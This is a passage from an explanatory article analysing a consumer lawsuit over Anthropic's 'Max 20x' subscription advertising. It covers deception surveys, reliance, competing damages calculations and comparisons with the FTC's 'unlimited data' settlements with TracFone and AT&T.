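The subscribers must still present evidence that the advertising was deceptive. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Tse explained that whether an advertisement is deceptive is usually a question of fact, so judges rarely dismiss CLRA claims on this ground this early in a case.

The Ninth Circuit said in *Clemens v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008) that plaintiffs do not need a survey to show that buyers were likely to be deceived, but that "a few isolated examples" of deception are not enough. The four complaints that Kahn quotes and the Reddit comment in Engadget might count as only a few isolated examples, so a survey would be safer.

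The subscribers' expert could show the original sales pages to several hundred people who might buy an AI subscription, then ask what "20x more usage than Pro" means. A control group would see the same pages with "per session" added. Suppose 60% of the first group and 20% of the control group think the plan gives twenty times as much usage per week or month. Some people misread any advertisement, so the expert would subtract the 20% and attribute the remaining 40 percentage points to the missing words.

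Anthropic would probably commission its own survey, and the results could differ a good deal depending on whether the respondents were newcomers or Pro customers, who have already used five-hour sessions. The wording of the questions also matters. Asking how much usage people would get "per month" prompts them to think in months, but an open question may produce answers such as "a lot more", which help neither side. Both experts would also have to exclude people who had read about the lawsuit.

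To prove negligent misrepresentation, the subscribers must show that buyers relied on the multiplier. Courts can often infer reliance for a whole class if the statement would have mattered to a reasonable buyer. The multiplier very likely would have, because it was in the plan's name and was the main difference between the plans.

### What a subscriber lost

Even if the subscribers prove deception, the refund depends heavily on how the court values the usage they received. These sums are illustrations for one month of Max 20x. The third column uses the weekly ratio of 6 from Kahn's complaint, and the last uses the ratio of 10 that Anthropic now publishes:

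| Way of valuing the usage | Calculation at a ratio of 6 | Loss at a ratio of 6 | Loss at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max 5x's price per hour | $200 − $171 | $29 | $0 |
| Pro's price | $200 − (6 × $20) | $80 | $0 |
| Half of Max 5x's price per hour, as "Save 50%" implies | $200 − $86 | $114 | $100 |
| Price cut in proportion to the promise | $200 − (6/20 × $200) | $140 | $100 |

The $171 in the first row is what 240 hours of Sonnet a week would cost at the price Max 5x customers paid for 140 hours (240 ÷ 140 × $100). At Pro's price, the subscriber received $120 of usage for $200. Under the last method, which doesn't use the other plans' prices, a customer who received six twentieths of the promised usage should pay six twentieths of the price.

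At a ratio of ten, the first two methods give no loss, because ten Pro subscriptions or two Max 5x subscriptions also cost $200. The subscribers could prove that Anthropic supplied only half the promised weekly usage and still recover nothing if the court chose either method.

On Max 5x, a ratio of 3.5 means a loss of $30 a month, whether the court values the missing usage at Pro's price or reduces the Max 5x price in proportion. If the real ratio was five, there was no loss. Kahn had paid for about four months of Max 5x and two of Max 20x when he sued, so his losses would range from about $57 to $400. For 10,000 people who each paid for a year of Max 20x, the total would be between $3.4 million and $16.8 million.

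The legal claim affects how damages are measured. Contract law normally tries to give buyers the value of what the seller promised. At Pro's price, twenty allowances were worth $400 and the subscriber received $120 worth, a shortfall of $280, which is more than the plan cost. A court might well be reluctant to award that much, and Kahn asks only for the overpayment in his contract claim. For misrepresentation, California courts more often compare the price the buyer paid with the value received.

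The method for calculating damages also has to measure the harm from the specific wrong alleged. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class of cable customers because their expert had calculated the combined effect of four kinds of conduct when only one was still at issue. If a jury accepted Kahn's argument about "20x" but not the one about "Save 50%", a refund based on the missing discount would fail.

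None of these calculations shows how much less people would have paid if they had known about the weekly ratio. An expert could estimate that by asking people to choose between imaginary plans with different prices, session allowances and weekly caps, then calculating how much they value each feature. In *Lytle v. Nutramax* (2024), a case about a joint supplement for dogs, the Ninth Circuit allowed class certification based on a survey of this kind that the expert had designed but not yet carried out.

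Anthropic has a good argument based on its own pricing, because it kept the plan at $200 when it published the tenfold weekly multiplier in October. If customers kept buying, perhaps knowing the multiplier did not reduce what they would pay. But Anthropic also began removing the five-hour limit at the same time, which made the plan better. Its sales figures from before and after the change might help, if an expert could separate the effect of publishing the multiplier from the effect of removing the limit.

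Some customers may also have lost money by buying extra usage after they reached a cap, as Kahn says he did. Receipts would show how much they spent, but the court would have to decide how much of each purchase they would not have needed if they had received the promised allowance.

### Customers who stay after learning the facts

Kahn and Smith still subscribe, so Anthropic can argue that the plan must be worth the price to them, since they know how the limits work and have other AI tools to choose from. Dobrushskiy's measurements support this argument, because a customer who used the full weekly cap got far more computing than the same money would have bought through the API.

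The subscribers can reply that a plan may be worth its price to a customer and still be overpriced because of misleading advertising. Suppose a programmer values Max 20x at $300 a month and pays $200. If Anthropic could have charged only $160 with accurate advertising, the programmer has lost $40 a month. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed a similar argument from people who had bought locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label. The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them without the label.

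Anthropic's argument is stronger for payments that customers made after learning the facts. Those customers were no longer relying on the advertising, so damages for negligent misrepresentation probably would not cover those payments. The contract claim does not require the same kind of reliance, but Anthropic could argue that customers who knew about the weekly limits and renewed had accepted them. Other buyers may have kept paying because they did not know.

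### The "unlimited data" cases

The FTC, where Kahn's lawyers Monica Vaca and Kati Daffan were once officials, has sued two phone companies that sold "unlimited" data and then slowed down heavy users. It brought both cases in the federal court where Tse sits. On its own pages about TracFone (FTC, 2015) and AT&T Mobility (FTC), the agency gives these details:

| | TracFone | AT&T Mobility |
|---|---|---|
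| Advertising | "Unlimited" data for about $45 a month | "Unlimited" data |
| Alleged restriction | Slower data after 1 to 3 gigabytes in 30 days, and often none after 4 to 5 | Slower data after as little as 2 gigabytes in a billing period |
| Alleged disclosure | None until September 2013, then often in small print or on the back of packages | Inadequate |
| Outcome | Settlement in January 2015 | Settlement in November 2019 |
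| Payment | $40 million, for customers who filed claims | $60 million, in automatic partial refunds |

TracFone had about 25 million subscribers, according to the FTC's advice to other businesses. The agency alleged that TracFone had no technical reason to restrict data and that its internal documents cited high costs. According to Fortune (2015), AT&T denied wrongdoing and argued that the FTC had no authority over its data services. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2018, and AT&T settled the following year.

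The agency objected to TracFone's advertising rather than its restrictions. Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau when TracFone settled, said the agency would not challenge a company that clearly disclosed how it slowed customers' service, according to RV Mobile Internet. Kahn and Smith's main claims also concern disclosure, and they would have little to complain about if Anthropic had put the weekly multipliers beside the price.

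AT&T also agreed not to hide restrictions in fine print or behind hyperlinks. Vaca criticized Anthropic for a similar practice, telling reporters that customers had to click through several links to learn what "20x" meant.

The two cases also match different groups of Max buyers. The customers who got AT&T refunds had signed up before it began slowing data in 2011, so they resemble people who bought Max before the weekly caps began and stayed. TracFone was already restricting data when many of its customers signed up, just as Anthropic was already limiting usage when Kahn bought Max.

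But "unlimited" is a much easier claim to disprove than "20x more usage". Any cap on data contradicts "unlimited", whereas Max 20x did give twenty times Pro's usage in each session. Anthropic also told buyers that limits applied. AT&T and TracFone measured their limits over roughly the same period that customers paid for, so the FTC did not have to argue about whether customers thought the claim referred to a session or a month.

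The FTC also had an easier route to refunds because, as a government agency, it did not need to certify a class or show that customers had bought phones for personal use. Refunds would be harder for it to get today, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not obtain them through the kind of court action it had generally used. Private lawsuits such as Kahn's have therefore become more important for customers seeking refunds.

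Both companies settled, so neither case shows that a court would have found the advertising deceptive. The payments were also modest. AT&T's $60 million was about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers the FTC said it had slowed by October 2014. Only customers whose data AT&T had slowed qualified for refunds. If Anthropic settled on similar terms, it could use its records to pay only the Max subscribers who had reached a weekly cap, leaving out those who paid for "20x" but never reached the cap.
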